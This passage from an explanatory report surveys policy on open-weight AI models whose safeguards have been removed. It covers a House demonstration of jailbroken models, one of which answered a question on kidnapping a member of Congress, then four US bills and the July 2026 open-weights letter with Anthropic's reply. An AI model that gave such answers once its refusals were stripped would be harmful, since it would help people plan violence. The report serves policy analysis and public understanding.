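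The size of a modification is thus a poor guide to its effect on safety. A hospital that spends heavily to train a model on medical records might become a provider, while someone who removes all of a model's refusals in an afternoon would not. The marking duty could still apply to that person if they publish an image generator as their own product.

### Demonstrations in Congress

WXXI News reported in May 2026 that members of the US House of Representatives had attended a demonstration of altered models. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), the committee held the closed session in April with NCITE, a research consortium supported by the Department of Homeland Security. Members typed their own questions into American and foreign models whose names the organisers had concealed. The committee's chairman, Andrew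 Garbarino, asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

Members told reporters that the session gave them new urgency about regulating AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). On 1 September, NCITE repeated the demonstration for the whole of Congress, with seven laptops in the committee's hearing room (NCITE, 2026). The sessions showed that altered models will answer, but could not show whether the answers would work or how much they add to what a determined person could find elsewhere.

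The demonstrations were briefings and not legislation. Several bills deal with related risks, and the newsletter Control Plane, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describe four of them:

| Bill | Last reported stage | Main duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act | Passed by the House committee in autumn 2025 | The Department of Homeland Security assesses terrorist uses of AI every year |
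| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee in late November 2026 | Large AI companies keep the ability to shut down their systems |
| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced on 1 October 2026 | Government devices may not use Chinese open-weight models |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced on 10 November 2026 | Developers give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release |

None of the four is aimed at a person who removes a safeguard. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover a system only if its training cost over $100 million and its operator had earned at least $500 million from offering it in the previous year. A volunteer who gives away an altered model earns nothing from it, and so would fall outside the Act. A company that met both tests could shut down the system on its own servers, but not the copies other people had downloaded.

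The American AI Security Act comes closest to forbidding the removal of safety mechanisms, because it would require a new review when a developer deploys a substantially modified model. Regulations would have to define which models and changes this covers. Reviews would take up to 60 days, and someone who removes a model's refusals in order to misuse it is unlikely to wait for one.

### The letter of July 2026 and the reply

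The most heated argument has been over whether developers should publish powerful weights at all. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the leading American models, and reports followed that some US officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese models. On 24 July a group of companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against prohibiting open weights. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reported 77 signatories three days later, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August.

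The letter's signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still think a ban would be the wrong response, mainly because people who defend computer systems need models as capable as the attackers' models. They also argue that closed models can fail or be misused with fewer outsiders able to notice, so if everybody relies on a handful of them, the failure of any one would affect everybody. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

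Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop misuse, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to launch attacks. But Anthropic wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Amodei worries more about open-weight models than closed ones, partly because nobody can monitor how open weights are used or withdraw them.

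The two sides disagree most sharply about who gains from wide access. Amodei rejects the letter's claim that openness necessarily helps people develop safeguards or helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he worries that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. The signatories' argument is more persuasive for computer security, where a defender with a good model can find and repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. Neither document includes measurements, and Amodei says testing should settle the question.

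Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that how a company makes its money helps to predict its position in the dispute. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia, which signed, sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model. OpenAI is an exception, because it also sells closed models but signed.

Özcan and colleagues, at a research centre in Brussels, had made a fuller case for limits a year earlier. They proposed tiers of release, with the most capable models becoming open only when there is credible evidence that developers can reduce the risks. They pointed out that one company may freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. They also argued that the lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't show that open weights are safe, since the models keep getting more capable. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating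 open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's worries about cyberattacks credible but warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers. The firm also mentions lawyers' own reasons for wanting open models, such as analysing sensitive data.

Neither the letter nor the reply proposes to outlaw the removal of safeguards. Amodei's tests would apply earlier, while a developer can still decide not to publish. Given what Dombrowski and colleagues found, the tests would have to cover each open-weight model both with and without its refusals. They would also have to apply everywhere, since people can download a model published in any country. Amodei accepts this and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation, at least on preventing biological weapons.
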